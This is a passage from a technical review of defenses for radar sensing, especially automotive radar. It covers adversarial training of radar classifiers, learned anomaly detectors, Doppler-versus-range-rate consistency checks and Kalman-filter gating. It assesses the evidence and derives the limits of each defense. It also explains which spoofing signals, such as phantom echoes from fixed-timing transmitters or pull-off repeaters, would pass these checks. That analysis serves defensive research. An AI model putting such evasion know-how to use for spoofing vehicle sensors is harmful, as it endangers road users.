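What the standard network had learned may explain the broader effect. Maps of the areas that influenced its answers showed that it often relied on the background of the spectrogram. For example, it recognized floating swimmers largely by how much of the picture was background. The network trained with all three methods combined focused on the movement instead. The SAR study found a similar shift from background to target after adversarial training. This shift helps even without an attacker, because a radar network that identifies a scene by its background will struggle on a different road.

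Interference from other radars is a gap in this evidence. Zhou, Yu and colleagues use white noise to represent interference, clutter and distortion. But when chirps from another FMCW radar cross the victim radar's frequency, they cause short bursts with a structure that white noise lacks. Results with white noise are therefore weak evidence of how a network would perform in crowded traffic, and even weaker evidence for an attacker who imitates the radar's own chirps.

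Another option is to change the network's input. A cadence-velocity diagram applies one more Fourier transform along the time axis, which shows how often each velocity recurs. Czerkawski and colleagues kept only the magnitude, so the diagram no longer depends on when a movement happens. With standard training, Model A then classified 58% of attacked samples correctly instead of 0%. Adversarial training raised this to 81%, with 87% accuracy on clean data. These figures look far better than any in the first table, but they may not be comparable because Czerkawski and colleagues do not specify whether the limit of 0.1 applies before or after the transform. A change of 0.1 can be large in one representation and small in the other.

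Zhou, Yu and colleagues tested their network with cadence-velocity input on the same indoor collection. It made about half as many errors as the standard network under added noise, but twice as many when time steps were missing. For swimmers, whose short recordings often cut off part of a stroke, clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 78.5%. Automotive radar also has to classify people from brief, incomplete views, so a transform that depends on repeated movements may do more harm than good there.

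### Adversarial training combined with other defenses

The best headline figure comes from a system that combines adversarial training with other defenses. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) used 6,000 measured samples of three types of aircraft or other air targets. The samples were high-resolution range profiles, which record echo strength along the length of a single target. The defense trains a small network with fast adversarial training, which usually means a single-step method. It also passes the input through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added disturbances, and ends with an anomaly detector. The combination lowered the attack success rate to 9.2%, reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points and increased processing time by less than 20%.

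The 9.2% is hard to compare with the other results. Shen and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and a transferred attack, but they don't say which attack or what attack strength the figure refers to. The ultra-wideband and SAR results show that the same network can look robust at one strength limit and fail at three times that limit. The figure also measures the whole chain, so the contribution of adversarial training can't be separated out. It comes from profiles of single air targets, where the classifier doesn't have to separate a pedestrian from parked cars and guard rails.

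The success rate also depends on which parts of the chain the attack took into account. An attack computed against the classifier alone may fail after the denoising stage because the autoencoder alters the input in a way the attack did not allow for. An adaptive attacker would compute the change through the autoencoder and the classifier together, and would also try to keep the anomaly score low. Shen and colleagues do not state in their summary that they did this. They include a transferred attack in their assessment of the network's weaknesses, which is some test of an attacker with less knowledge, but they give no sign of having produced the altered profiles by radio. Ozbulak and colleagues observed in 2021 that many proposed defenses against adversarial inputs had later been found ineffective, so a designer needs to test a defense against an adaptive attack before relying on a low success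 rate.

If the anomaly detector rejects an altered profile, the attacker has failed to produce a wrong label, but the radar has also failed to identify the target. For a car, rejecting a pedestrian's profile can be as dangerous as misclassifying it.

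## Learned models that flag abnormal radar input

An anomaly detector can be trained on recordings of normal operation alone, without the examples of attacks that adversarial training requires. A designer fits a model to those recordings. The detector then computes a score $s(x)$ for how poorly each new input $x$ matches the model, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Such a detector could catch attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it may also reject unusual inputs that have nothing to do with an attack.

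### Reconstruction error, likelihood and known attacks

Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If it sees only normal data in training, it learns to rebuild only the patterns that occur there. *Spectrum Anomaly Detection in OFDMA Systems* (2026), which deals with communications signals, describes how reconstruction then fails for unfamiliar patterns, so that the gap between the input $x$ and the output $\hat{x}$ can serve as the score. Other detectors use a model that assigns each input a probability density $p(x)$, its likelihood, and treat a low value as the warning sign:

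$$s_{rec}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{lik}(x) = -\log p(x)$$

A likelihood can account for how much each part of the input normally varies, whereas plain reconstruction error weights deviations of the same size equally, even where the normal signal fluctuates a lot.

Either score needs a threshold, which can be chosen using only normal data. *RFI and Jamming Detection in Antenna Arrays with an LSTM Autoencoder* (2025) raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of the training errors, so about 5% of normal inputs trigger a false alarm. For a radar that makes one decision per 20 ms frame, that would be about five false alarms every two seconds. The detector had trouble with weak interference, and brief, intermittent jammers were the hardest to find, so it may also miss a modest false echo that lasts only a few frames.

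A designer who knows which attacks to expect can build a detector for those instead. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2024) did this for digitally altered radar images of vehicles and landscapes in *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*. Their detector first measures how unevenly an image's energy is spread over its Fourier spectrum and flags the image if the value is beyond a threshold. It then runs the remaining images through two classifiers, one with adversarial training and one without, and flags any image that they label differently. When attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.020, the detector correctly identified at least 95.73% of images as clean or attacked.

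In one test on vehicle images, the detector missed 246 of 5,172 attacked images, and 116 of those showed the same vehicle, the D7 bulldozer. The false rejection rate can't be determined from the accuracy figure alone. Half the test images were clean, so a detector with 95.73% accuracy could have rejected up to 8.5% of them. Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who would look for a change that makes both classifiers give the same wrong label and so passes the second step. There is also no particular reason to expect this kind of detector to flag a false echo, which looks nothing like the small pixel changes it was built to detect.

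### The spectrum expected at each speed

Stelzer and colleagues model normal data in more detail, but for a simpler signal than a car radar's. Their 24 GHz sensor points at the track bed beneath a train. It transmits at a constant frequency, so it cannot measure distance, and the ground is practically its only target. The train's speed therefore determines where the main peak lies in the Doppler spectrum.

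One network, the encoder, estimates the velocity $\hat{v}$ from the 2,048 frequency bins of a spectrum. Another, the decoder, works in the opposite direction. Given any velocity $v$, it predicts the log-magnitude $y_k$ of each bin $k$ as a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k(v)$ and variance $\sigma_k^2(v)$. Its training data were undisturbed spectra paired with accurate speeds from wheel sensors, satellite navigation and an optical sensor. The mismatch between a measured spectrum and a velocity is

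$$J(v) = \frac{1}{2\sum_k w_k}\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{(y_k-\mu_k(v))^2}{\sigma_k^2(v)} + \log\sigma_k^2(v)\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets measures each deviation relative to the bin's normal spread. A bin that lies 1.0 above its expected value contributes 4 if its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 1.0. The logarithm keeps the decoder from predicting a huge variance everywhere, which would make every spectrum fit. The weights $w_k$ make the strongest bins count up to six times as much as the weakest.

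Three scores follow from this function:

- The spectral anomaly score is the lowest mismatch at any velocity, $\min_v J(v)$. The software tries 1,389 velocities between −69.4 and 69.4 m/s and notes the best one, $v^*$. A high score means that the spectrum looks wrong for every speed.
- The conditional anomaly score is the mismatch at the encoder's estimate, $J(\hat{v})$.
- The absolute velocity disagreement is $|\hat{v}-v^*|$, the gap between the encoder's estimate and the best-fitting velocity.

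If the spectral score is low but the conditional score is high, the spectrum looks normal for some other speed, so the encoder's speed estimate is probably wrong. The conditional score alone cannot distinguish a bad spectrum from a bad estimate. The search over velocities takes little computation on the train because an engineer can compute and store the decoder's predictions in advance.

### Results on railway recordings

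Stelzer and colleagues trained on 200,000 frames from 20 railway routes and tested on 20,000 from ten others, in varying weather and ground conditions. The recordings contained only normal operation, so they added five kinds of synthetic disturbance to the test spectra. They compared their scores with three conventional indicators, including the height of the main peak above the noise.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed spectrum scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

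| Disturbance | Best conventional indicator | Spectral anomaly score | Conditional anomaly score | Velocity disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spectrum shifted by 4 bins | 0.563 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.686 |
| Whole spectrum shifted by 16 bins | 0.692 | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Extra peak, 10% of the energy | 0.861 | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.897 |
| Extra peak, 60% of the energy | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
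| Main peak weakened by 25% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Added noise, SNR 20 dB | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.585 |
| Added noise, SNR 30 dB | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.502 |

The learned model helped most with extra peaks of modest strength and with shifts. Stelzer and colleagues also weakened the main peak and spread its lost energy over the rest of the spectrum as clutter. The learned model added nothing in this case because the ordinary peak-to-noise ratio already detected the change perfectly. That ratio might therefore also reveal a removal attack that buries an echo in noise.

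Defenders can learn the most from shifted spectra. At this sensor's sampling rate and mounting angle, one bin corresponds to roughly 0.3 m/s, so a spectrum shifted by four bins resembles that of a train moving about 1.3 m/s faster or slower. The shifted spectrum is wrong only because the train isn't moving at that speed, and a model given only the spectrum has little evidence of that.

A detector with an AUROC near 1 can still miss many disturbances at a tolerable false alarm rate. If the scores of normal and disturbed spectra followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.969 would catch about 62% of disturbances at a false alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.752 would catch about 9%. Stelzer and colleagues point out that rejecting measurements would require calibrated criteria, which they did not develop.

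The velocity disagreement did better as an estimate of the encoder's error. With the strongest extra peaks, the encoder was wrong by 12.5 m/s on average, while the best-fitting velocity $v^*$ was off by only 0.46 m/s. The disagreement therefore nearly equalled the encoder's error, with a correlation of 0.993. On undisturbed spectra the encoder was more accurate, with an error of 0.15 m/s against 0.34 m/s for $v^*$, so it makes sense to keep the encoder and use $v^*$ as a check. But the check works only while $v^*$ stays close to the true velocity. If an attacker replaced the whole spectrum with a convincing one for another speed, both estimates would shift to that speed and the disagreement would stay small.

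Stelzer and colleagues did not test attacks on the sensor, and they leave natural disturbances to future work. The decoder ignores phase, so the spectral score cannot detect a disturbance that changes only phase. This would be a serious gap on a car radar, where phase differences between antennas give the bearing. Car radar data is also harder to model. On the train, one number determines most of the spectrum, whereas a range-Doppler map of a street may contain any number of objects at different distances and velocities. A model that accepts all of those scenes will probably also accept a scene with an extra echo.

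### Genuine scenes that look abnormal

What counts as an anomaly depends on the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) trains an autoencoder on radar profiles that contain only sea clutter and receiver noise, so that it flags real targets as anomalies. A defender who used the same detector to discard suspicious input would discard those targets.

Roth and Sezgin (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Sensing Security*, developed a much lighter method that raises the same problem. Instead of a neural network, it uses a moving average or a similar filter to predict the next measurement from earlier ones. For $K$ measured features $y$ and their predicted values $\hat{y}$, the score is

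$$h = \frac{1}{K}\,(y-\hat{y})^{H}\,\Gamma\,(y-\hat{y})$$

where $H$ marks the conjugate transpose and $\Gamma$ gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 500 measurements in an empty office, plus a small margin. Each evaluation took less than 2 ms on a PC, so computation would hardly stand in the way of using it.

Roth and Sezgin's case study used Wi-Fi, with an eavesdropper running the detector. Two routers stood about 4.5 m apart, one of them outside the room, and the anomaly was a person walking through the office. Scores based on how much the signal fluctuated detected the movement well, but some variants also raised false alarms while the person stood still. They plot when each variant detected motion but give no detection or false alarm rates. On a car, a similar score could jump when a pedestrian steps out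 from behind a van, so the defense might reject the radar's input just when the car needs it.

The filters keep adapting so that slow changes in temperature or surroundings don't cause permanent alarms. A normal measurement enters the running average with a weight of 0.02 and a flagged one with 0.001. At one measurement every 0.2 seconds, the average absorbs about 63% of a lasting change within 200 seconds, even if the detector flags every measurement. A transmitter that stays on for several minutes would become part of the normal background. This matters little for a radar on a car that passes the transmitter in seconds, but more for one fixed at a junction.

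Rain, an unusual vehicle, a multipath ghost or another car's radar can all raise the anomaly score. Adding such scenes to the training data reduces false alarms, but it also makes the model accept a wider range of inputs, which may include a phantom. A false alarm does far less harm if the car keeps the suspicious detection and checks it against its camera than if it deletes the detection.

### Attacks that look normal

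Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, argue that anomaly-based defenses all assume an attack leaves a detectable anomaly. In their view, these defenses make attacks harder but fail against an attacker whose signal matches what the sensor would receive from a real event. They include in this category Roth and Sezgin's method and mmGuard, a countermeasure to physical attacks on millimetre-wave radar that Geng and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026.

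A simple bound supports this argument. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the measurements that genuine scenes produce and those that the attack produces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that sees only these measurements,

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack}) \le P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{genuine}) + D$$

If the attack is a perfect imitation, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches 1% of attacks, however large its network.

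Kortz and colleagues tested in a laboratory how closely an attacker can imitate recorded human movement. They placed a panel of 256 electronically switched reflectors beside the antennas of a vector network analyser, a precise measuring instrument, working around 5.57 GHz, and used the panel to reproduce recordings of people walking, clapping and sitting down. For a single antenna link at one frequency, the copies differed from the recordings by about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with 0.008% between two measurements of an unchanged scene. They counted an attack as successful if a detector with a 1% false positive rate would accept the copy as a repeat measurement of the original. The success rate approached 100% as the victim's noise increased. It fell when the victim measured more antenna links and a wider band together, because one panel setting then had to match many values at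 once. On ordinary Wi-Fi devices, with an attacker who could not observe the victim's channel directly, the average error was much larger, at about 3.5% of the signal's energy across the 20 MHz band.

The laboratory experiments also show where anomaly detection works. An earlier attack of this type, RISiren, switches a reflecting panel between two states to fake a Doppler signature. It can mislead a classifier that uses only Doppler data, but it leaves a rectangular pattern in the raw signal that natural movement does not produce. A detector needs the raw signal to find this pattern, and many automotive sensors do not output it.

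These results don't carry over directly to a car radar. The attacker had to place the panel close to the victim's equipment, and the surroundings had to stay unchanged between preparation and attack, which rarely happens in traffic. A repeater may achieve something similar more simply. It returns the radar's own signal, so a single echo from it can have much the same shape as a genuine one.

A high likelihood doesn't prove that an input is genuine either. The odds that it is genuine are

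$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid x)}{P(\text{attack}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x\mid\text{attack})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{attack})}$$

A model trained on normal data estimates $p(x\mid\text{genuine})$ but not $p(x\mid\text{attack})$. It therefore cannot account for an attacker who imitates the most ordinary echo possible, which makes $p(x\mid\text{attack})$ large for inputs where $p(x\mid\text{genuine})$ is also large.

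Stelzer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a high likelihood need not mean that an input resembles the training data. For example, if the 2,048 bins of a spectrum vary independently, a model can measure each bin's deviation from its expected value in standard deviations and add up the squares. For genuine spectra, the sum is about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. An artificial, noise-free spectrum that equals the expected value in every bin has a sum of zero, so it gets the highest possible likelihood even though its sum is 32 standard deviations below the average for genuine spectra. Rejecting unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch this spectrum, but not a replayed recording that includes its natural noise.

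## Comparing Doppler velocity with the change in range

A learned detector compares radar input with recordings of normal operation. A physical check compares two measurements of the same object with each other, so it needs no training data. The simplest one compares an object's Doppler velocity with its range rate, and its argument has three premises:

1. For a real reflector, the Doppler velocity equals the range rate.
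2. The radar measures the two separately.
3. A careless attacker changes one without changing the other to match.

If these premises hold, a disagreement larger than the measurement errors reveals an attack. Agreement is much weaker evidence that there is no attack, because the third premise applies to only some attackers.

An echo's delay and phase both depend on the length of the round trip, so they must change together.

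*On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) states that a typical FMCW sensor outputs distance and Doppler velocity as separate measurements. The check can therefore run on an ordinary list of detections. The two measurements aren't fully independent, because the Doppler shift slightly changes the beat frequency used to calculate distance. For a 77 GHz radar whose chirps rise by 12.8 MHz per microsecond, a speed of 10 m/s shifts the measured distance by about 6 cm. At constant speed this shift is the same in every frame, so it cancels when the range rate is calculated.

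### Origins in military radar

The third premise comes from decades of experience with military tracking radars. Such a radar follows one target by monitoring a narrow window of distances around it, called a range gate. This term is unrelated to the gate of a consistency check.

Annulli's *Range Gate Pull-Off (RangeDeception)* describes a repeater on the target that returns a false echo on top of the real one and strengthens the false echo until the radar lowers its gain. The repeater then delays the false echo more and more, and the radar's range window follows it away from the target. When the repeater switches off, the window is empty and the radar has to start searching again.

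In the linear version, Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, give the false distance as

$$r^{false}_k = r^{true}_k + v_{po}\,(t_k-t_0)$$

where $v_{po}$ is the pull-off velocity and $t_0$ the start of the attack. If the repeater only delays the signal, the Doppler velocity is still that of the real target, so the range rate and the Doppler velocity disagree by exactly $v_{po}$. At 5 m/s, the false echo is 10 m off after two seconds. RF Essentials, an engineering reference site, lists this comparison among the countermeasures.

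*Research on the Effect of Range Gate Pull-Off Jamming* (Shi, Luo and Wang, 2012) proposes recognizing the attack from changes in the echo's frequency shift. *Anti-vessel end-guidance radar ECCM against deception jamming of range gate pull off* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2009), which deals with radars that guide anti-ship missiles, combines the velocity of the tracking window with the receiver's gain, the CFAR output and the size of the echo.

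The opposite attack shifts the frequency and leaves the delay alone. Emsopedia's *Velocity Gate Pull-Off* describes a repeater that captures the radar's Doppler filter and slowly sweeps the false frequency away from the true one. The Doppler velocity then drifts while the distance keeps changing at the old rate. A US Navy course text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists notes that Doppler processing can make deception harder because the deceiver has to imitate the proper frequency shift. Deception is still possible, and Calatrava and colleagues also list a combined attack that changes distance and velocity together.

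A car radar reports every peak it detects, so the real echo usually stays on the list with the false one. The comparison of Doppler velocity with the change in range works the same way.

### The test statistic and its variance

Suppose the radar measures distances $R_1,\dots,R_n$ to an object in $n$ frames, spaced $\Delta t$ apart, and each distance has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the range rate:

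$$\hat v_R = \frac{\sum_k (t_k-\bar t)\,R_k}{\sum_k (t_k-\bar t)^2}$$

Each error enters the slope with weight $(t_k-\bar t)/\sum_j(t_j-\bar t)^2$. Squaring the weights and adding them up gives a variance of $s^2/\sum_k(t_k-\bar t)^2$. For evenly spaced frames the sum in the denominator is $\Delta t^2\,n(n^2-1)/12$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_R) = \frac{12\,s^2}{n(n^2-1)\,\Delta t^2}$$

The test statistic is the disagreement $r = |\hat v_R - v_D|$, where $v_D$ is the Doppler velocity. If its error $\sigma_D$ is independent of the range errors, the variances add, and a three-sigma gate is

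$$g = 3\sqrt{\frac{12\,s^2}{n(n^2-1)\,\Delta t^2}+\sigma_D^2}$$

For ten frames 0.05 s apart and a range error of 0.1 m, the variance of the range rate is $0.12/(990\times0.0025) = 0.0485$, or an error of 0.22 m/s. A Doppler error of 0.1 m/s adds a variance of 0.01, giving a combined error of 0.242 m/s and a gate of 0.73 m/s.

| Frames | Time from first to last | Error of range rate | Three-sigma gate |
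|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 s | 2.83 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| 5 | 0.20 s | 0.63 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 10 | 0.45 s | 0.22 m/s | 0.73 m/s |
| 20 | 0.95 s | 0.08 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

The test is nearly useless with only two frames. With twenty frames, it takes almost a second, during which a car at highway speed travels about 30 m.

With this gate, the check also rejects some genuine objects and misses some phantoms. If errors are normally distributed, it rejects a genuine object in 0.27% of tests, so it has a 5% chance of rejecting a given object at least once in twenty separate tests over ten seconds. It catches a phantom with a true mismatch of 0.73 m/s only half the time. The mismatch must be about 1.1 m/s for the check to catch the phantom 95% of the time.

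Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the range rate. Averaging ten independent Doppler measurements would shrink the gate only from 0.73 to 0.67 m/s. *Radar Measurements*, a textbook chapter by Blair, Richards and Long, gives a lower limit on the variance of a Doppler measurement that also has $M(M^2-1)$ in the denominator, where $M$ is the number of samples. The formulas are similar because Doppler velocity is also calculated from a slope, that of phase over time. Doppler velocity is more precise than the range rate because the radar measures phase in fractions of a 3.9 mm wavelength.

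For a strong echo from a car, most of the 0.1 m range error comes from the car itself, which is much larger than a single point. By the formula that Blair and colleagues give for chirps, receiver noise alone would permit an error as small as about 6 mm with 1 GHz of bandwidth and an SNR of 20 dB. This minimum rises as the echo weakens, so faint objects need a wider gate.

A designer can also estimate the spread from the measurements themselves. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They compare the mean velocity from the Doppler shift, $\mu_{Dop}$, with the mean velocity from successive distances, $\mu_{ToF}$, using a two-sample t-test:

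$$t = \frac{|\mu_{Dop}-\mu_{ToF}|}{S_{pooled}\sqrt{2/n}}$$

Here $S_{pooled}$ is the combined spread of the two sets of velocities. A noisier object automatically gets a wider gate, and nobody has to know $s$ in advance. With radar, however, the t-test would overestimate the error if each velocity came from two neighbouring frames. Every distance in the middle of the window would then appear in two velocities with opposite signs, so its error would cancel in the mean, but the test assumes independent samples. With the numbers above, it would give an error of 0.94 m/s when the real one was 0.33 m/s, and it would accept phantoms that a fitted line would detect.

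### Why genuine objects fail the test

**Velocity ambiguity** produces the largest false disagreements. The 77 GHz example radar has a limit of 12.5 m/s, so its measured velocities repeat every 25 m/s. A car closing at 30 m/s shows a Doppler velocity of 5 m/s, and the test finds a disagreement of 25 m/s. The check can allow for this by subtracting the nearest multiple of 25 m/s from the disagreement, but then a phantom with a randomly chosen velocity passes about 6% of the time. Fast objects also violate the usual assumption that an object moves much less than one range cell per frame. *Terahertz Radar Inversion for Range-Resolved Solids Concentration Profiling in Gas–Solid Flows* (2026) relies on this assumption when applying FMCW radar to streams of particles. A car closing at 30 m/s moves 0.6 m in 20 ms, or four cells of 0.15 m, which smears its echo and increases the range error.

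**Acceleration** makes the two velocities disagree if they belong to different moments. Under constant acceleration, the fitted line gives the velocity in the middle of the window. A Doppler velocity from the last of ten frames is 0.225 s newer, so a car braking at 8 m/s² produces a disagreement of 1.8 m/s, well over twice the gate. Averaging the Doppler velocity over the same ten frames removes this error if the acceleration is constant, and leaves less than 0.1 m/s if the deceleration builds up quickly, at 20 m/s³. According to Hu and colleagues, acceleration also broadens the Doppler spectrum, which can make it unclear which peak to use. The effect is small in a 20 ms frame, because hard braking changes the velocity by only 0.16 m/s.

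Extended objects are harder to deal with. A car 4.5 m long spans about 30 range cells, and its strongest reflecting point can jump from the bumper to a wheel arch as the angle changes. A jump of 1 m halfway through the ten-frame window changes the fitted range rate by 3 m/s, and a jump of 24 cm is enough to reach the gate. After a large jump, the distances no longer lie on a straight line, so a check could detect this and postpone the decision instead of rejecting the car. The 24 cm jump leaves deviations of only about 6 cm from the line, which are hard to distinguish from the assumed noise of 10 cm. Setting $s$ to 0.3 m to allow for such jumps widens the gate to 2.0 m/s.

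Turning vehicles also complicate the Doppler comparison because their parts move at different speeds. At a yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second, two points 2 m apart across the line of sight differ by 1 m/s in radial velocity.

The mismatch between Doppler velocity and change in range can be especially large for wheels and limbs. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the car's speed, while the point touching the road is stationary. A walking person's foot alternates between standing still and moving much faster than the body. Over half a second, the measured distance follows the whole body, so a Doppler peak from a wheel or foot can fail the test by several metres per second.

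The remedy is to test the object as a whole, for instance with the median velocity of its points, and to keep the outliers because networks need them. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) cites a pre-crash detector that uses these micro-Doppler signatures. Deleting every point with an odd velocity would remove them. However, the signatures don't prove that an object is real, because Calatrava and colleagues report false targets that imitate rotation and vibration.

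**Wrong association** means that the tracker attributes echoes from different objects to one. If the last of ten distances belongs to another car 3 m farther away, the fitted range rate is off by 3.3 m/s. Rows of identical posts can cause errors that last longer. When the radar's car covers about one post spacing per frame, the tracker may match each post to the next and report a constant distance, while the Doppler velocity shows the car's full speed. The tracker can avoid many of these errors by using Doppler velocity to predict the next distance. However, this already applies a version of the consistency test, so the later check receives only objects that have passed it.

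### Half the velocity: one-way signals

An echo makes a round trip, but a signal from an independent transmitter travels only one way. Hu and colleagues derive what this does to the Doppler shift. For a relative speed $v$ along the line of sight and a transmitted frequency $f_0$,

$$\Delta f_{echo} \approx \frac{2f_0v}{c}, \qquad \Delta f_{one\text{-}way} \approx \frac{f_0v}{c}$$

The sensor assumes the signal made a round trip, so it reports half the transmitter's real speed unless the attacker corrects the frequency. The laboratory setup measured the Doppler shift of laser light from a mirror on a motorized slider, with a velocity error of about 3%, but the results on detecting attacks are numerical. The method also has little motion to measure when the relative speed is close to zero, as it often is between cars in the same lane.

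Intel filed a patent application in June 2021 that builds on the same factor of two. Lesi, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Range Doppler Consistency Check for Radar Ghost Target Detection*, describe software that works outside the radar and needs only its list of distances and velocities:

1. If one target has half the velocity of another, the software flags the slower one as a potential phantom. The idea is that the faster one may be the attacker's vehicle, whose ordinary echo the radar also receives.
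2. The software orders a change in the car's own speed. If the flagged target's velocity is steady, it requests the largest safe change. It brakes if the target is accelerating and speeds up if the target is slowing down. A lane change is an alternative.
3. It predicts the target's distance from the measured Doppler velocity $\tilde v$ and the time $T_s$ between measurements:
$$\tilde r(k) = \tilde r(k-1) + \tilde v(k)\,T_s$$
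4. If the measured distance differs from the prediction by at least a threshold, it confirms the phantom. The suggested thresholds for a target at 50 m are 5, 10 or 15 m, or a value based on the radar's range error.

The half-velocity flag will often be triggered by ordinary traffic. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s past parked vehicles and behind a lorry doing 10 m/s. Relative to the car, the parked vehicles approach at 20 m/s and the lorry at 10 m/s, so the software flags the lorry. It will also flag any other vehicle travelling in the same direction at half the car's speed while something stationary is in view. The flag misses repeaters, because their signal makes the full round trip. It can therefore select targets for a closer look, as it does in the application, but cannot justify rejecting them. That decision depends on the comparison in steps 3 and 4.

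### Is the range rate halved as well?

Let an independent transmitter at distance $d$ send each chirp a fixed time $t_0$ after the radar sends its own. The signal arrives with a total delay of $t_0 + d/c$. The radar treats the whole delay as a round trip and computes

$$R = \frac{c}{2}\left(t_0+\frac{d}{c}\right) = \frac{c\,t_0}{2}+\frac{d}{2}, \qquad \dot R = \frac{\dot d}{2}$$

The phase also changes with $d$ instead of $2d$, so the Doppler velocity is $\dot d/2$, the same as the range rate. If a car approaches a roadside transmitter at 20 m/s, the phantom comes closer at 10 m/s by both measurements, as a real vehicle driving ahead at 10 m/s would. A purely passive comparison of Doppler velocity with range rate cannot detect the phantom, however small the gate.

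| Source of the signal | Range rate | Doppler velocity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object | $\dot d$ | $\dot d$ | 0 |
| Repeater with a constant delay | $\dot d$ | $\dot d$ | 0 |
| Repeater with a growing delay and no frequency shift | $\dot d+v_{po}$ | $\dot d$ | $v_{po}$ |
| Independent transmitter with fixed timing | $\dot d/2$ | $\dot d/2$ | 0 |
| Independent transmitter that keeps the phantom's distance on a planned course with speed $u$, without correcting the phase | $u$ | $\dot d/2$ | $u-\dot d/2$ |

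The passive test therefore catches attackers who manipulate only one of the phantom's Doppler velocity and its change in range. It misses devices that manipulate neither, and devices that manipulate both correctly.

The test has some extra value because imperfect clocks make fixed timing difficult to achieve. A clock error of one part in a billion makes a phantom drift at 0.15 m/s. If a single clock drives both the chirp timing and the carrier frequency, the range rate and Doppler velocity shift together and still agree. But if the attacker corrects only the timing, a remaining frequency error of five parts in a billion shifts the Doppler velocity enough to reach the 0.73 m/s gate.

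The derivation also undermines Intel's manoeuvre. Lesi and colleagues assume that the attacker sets the false distance separately, while the Doppler velocity responds to the car's change of speed. If the attacker's timing is fixed, both the distance and the Doppler velocity respond. When the car slows by 3 m/s, the phantom's range rate and Doppler velocity each change by 1.5 m/s, so the predicted distance still matches the measured one. The manoeuvre can expose a phantom whose distance follows a planned course regardless of the car's motion. For such a phantom, the same slowdown widens the gap between prediction and measurement by 1.5 m every second, and the gap reaches the 5 m threshold after 3.3 seconds. Lesi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adjusts the timing during the manoeuvre may keep the gap below the threshold. They suggest that the car then change lanes or brake to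 a stop, but this may be what the attacker wanted. The application illustrates the manoeuvre with plots but gives no detection or false rejection rates.

Comparing the phantom's closing speed with the car's own speed would work better against one-way signals. When the car slows by 3 m/s, its closing speed towards an object at constant velocity drops by 3 m/s, but its closing speed towards a one-way phantom drops by only 1.5 m/s. That difference is many times the Doppler error. Hu and colleagues use a similar comparison in their simplest case, where all genuine objects are known to be stationary and the sensor can calculate the expected Doppler shift from its own speed.

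On a road, a car ahead that slows by 1.5 m/s at the same moment looks just like the phantom, and drivers in a queue tend to brake together. The software would need several speed changes to tell the two apart. Normal driving provides some of these, though perhaps not in the few seconds before a car reaches the phantom. Changing the radar's chirps is another way to test a suspicious signal, and it doesn't require the car to brake.

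## Consistency of detections over successive frames

A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, so it can test whether a new detection lies where the object's earlier motion would place it. Real objects mostly persist and move smoothly. The test relies on this, and also assumes that false objects flicker, jump and appear suddenly, which depends on the attacker.

### Predicting the next detection

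Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a repeated negotiation between prediction and measurement. For each object, the filter stores an estimate $\hat x$, such as distance and velocity, and a matrix $P$ that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Each frame brings four steps:

1. The filter moves the object ahead at its current velocity and adds uncertainty $Q$ for unknown acceleration:
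$$\hat x^- = A\hat x, \qquad P^- = APA^\top + Q$$
2. It subtracts the predicted measurement from the actual measurement $z$. The difference $\nu$ is the innovation, and $S$ is its expected spread, which includes the measurement noise $R$. The matrix $C$ picks out the quantities that the radar measures:
$$\nu = z - C\hat x^-, \qquad S = CP^-C^\top + R$$
3. It squares the innovation, normalizes it by that spread and compares the result with a gate $\gamma$:
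$$d^2 = \nu^\top S^{-1}\nu \le \gamma$$
4. If the detection passes, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it.

If the errors are normally distributed and the motion model is right, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured quantity. For distance and Doppler velocity together, a gate of 9.21 accepts 99% of genuine detections. Suppose $S$ corresponds to independent errors with standard deviations of 0.15 m and 0.15 m/s. A detection off by 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s has $d^2 = 4+4 = 8$ and passes, while one off by 0.5 m but with the right velocity has $d^2 \approx 11.1$ and fails.

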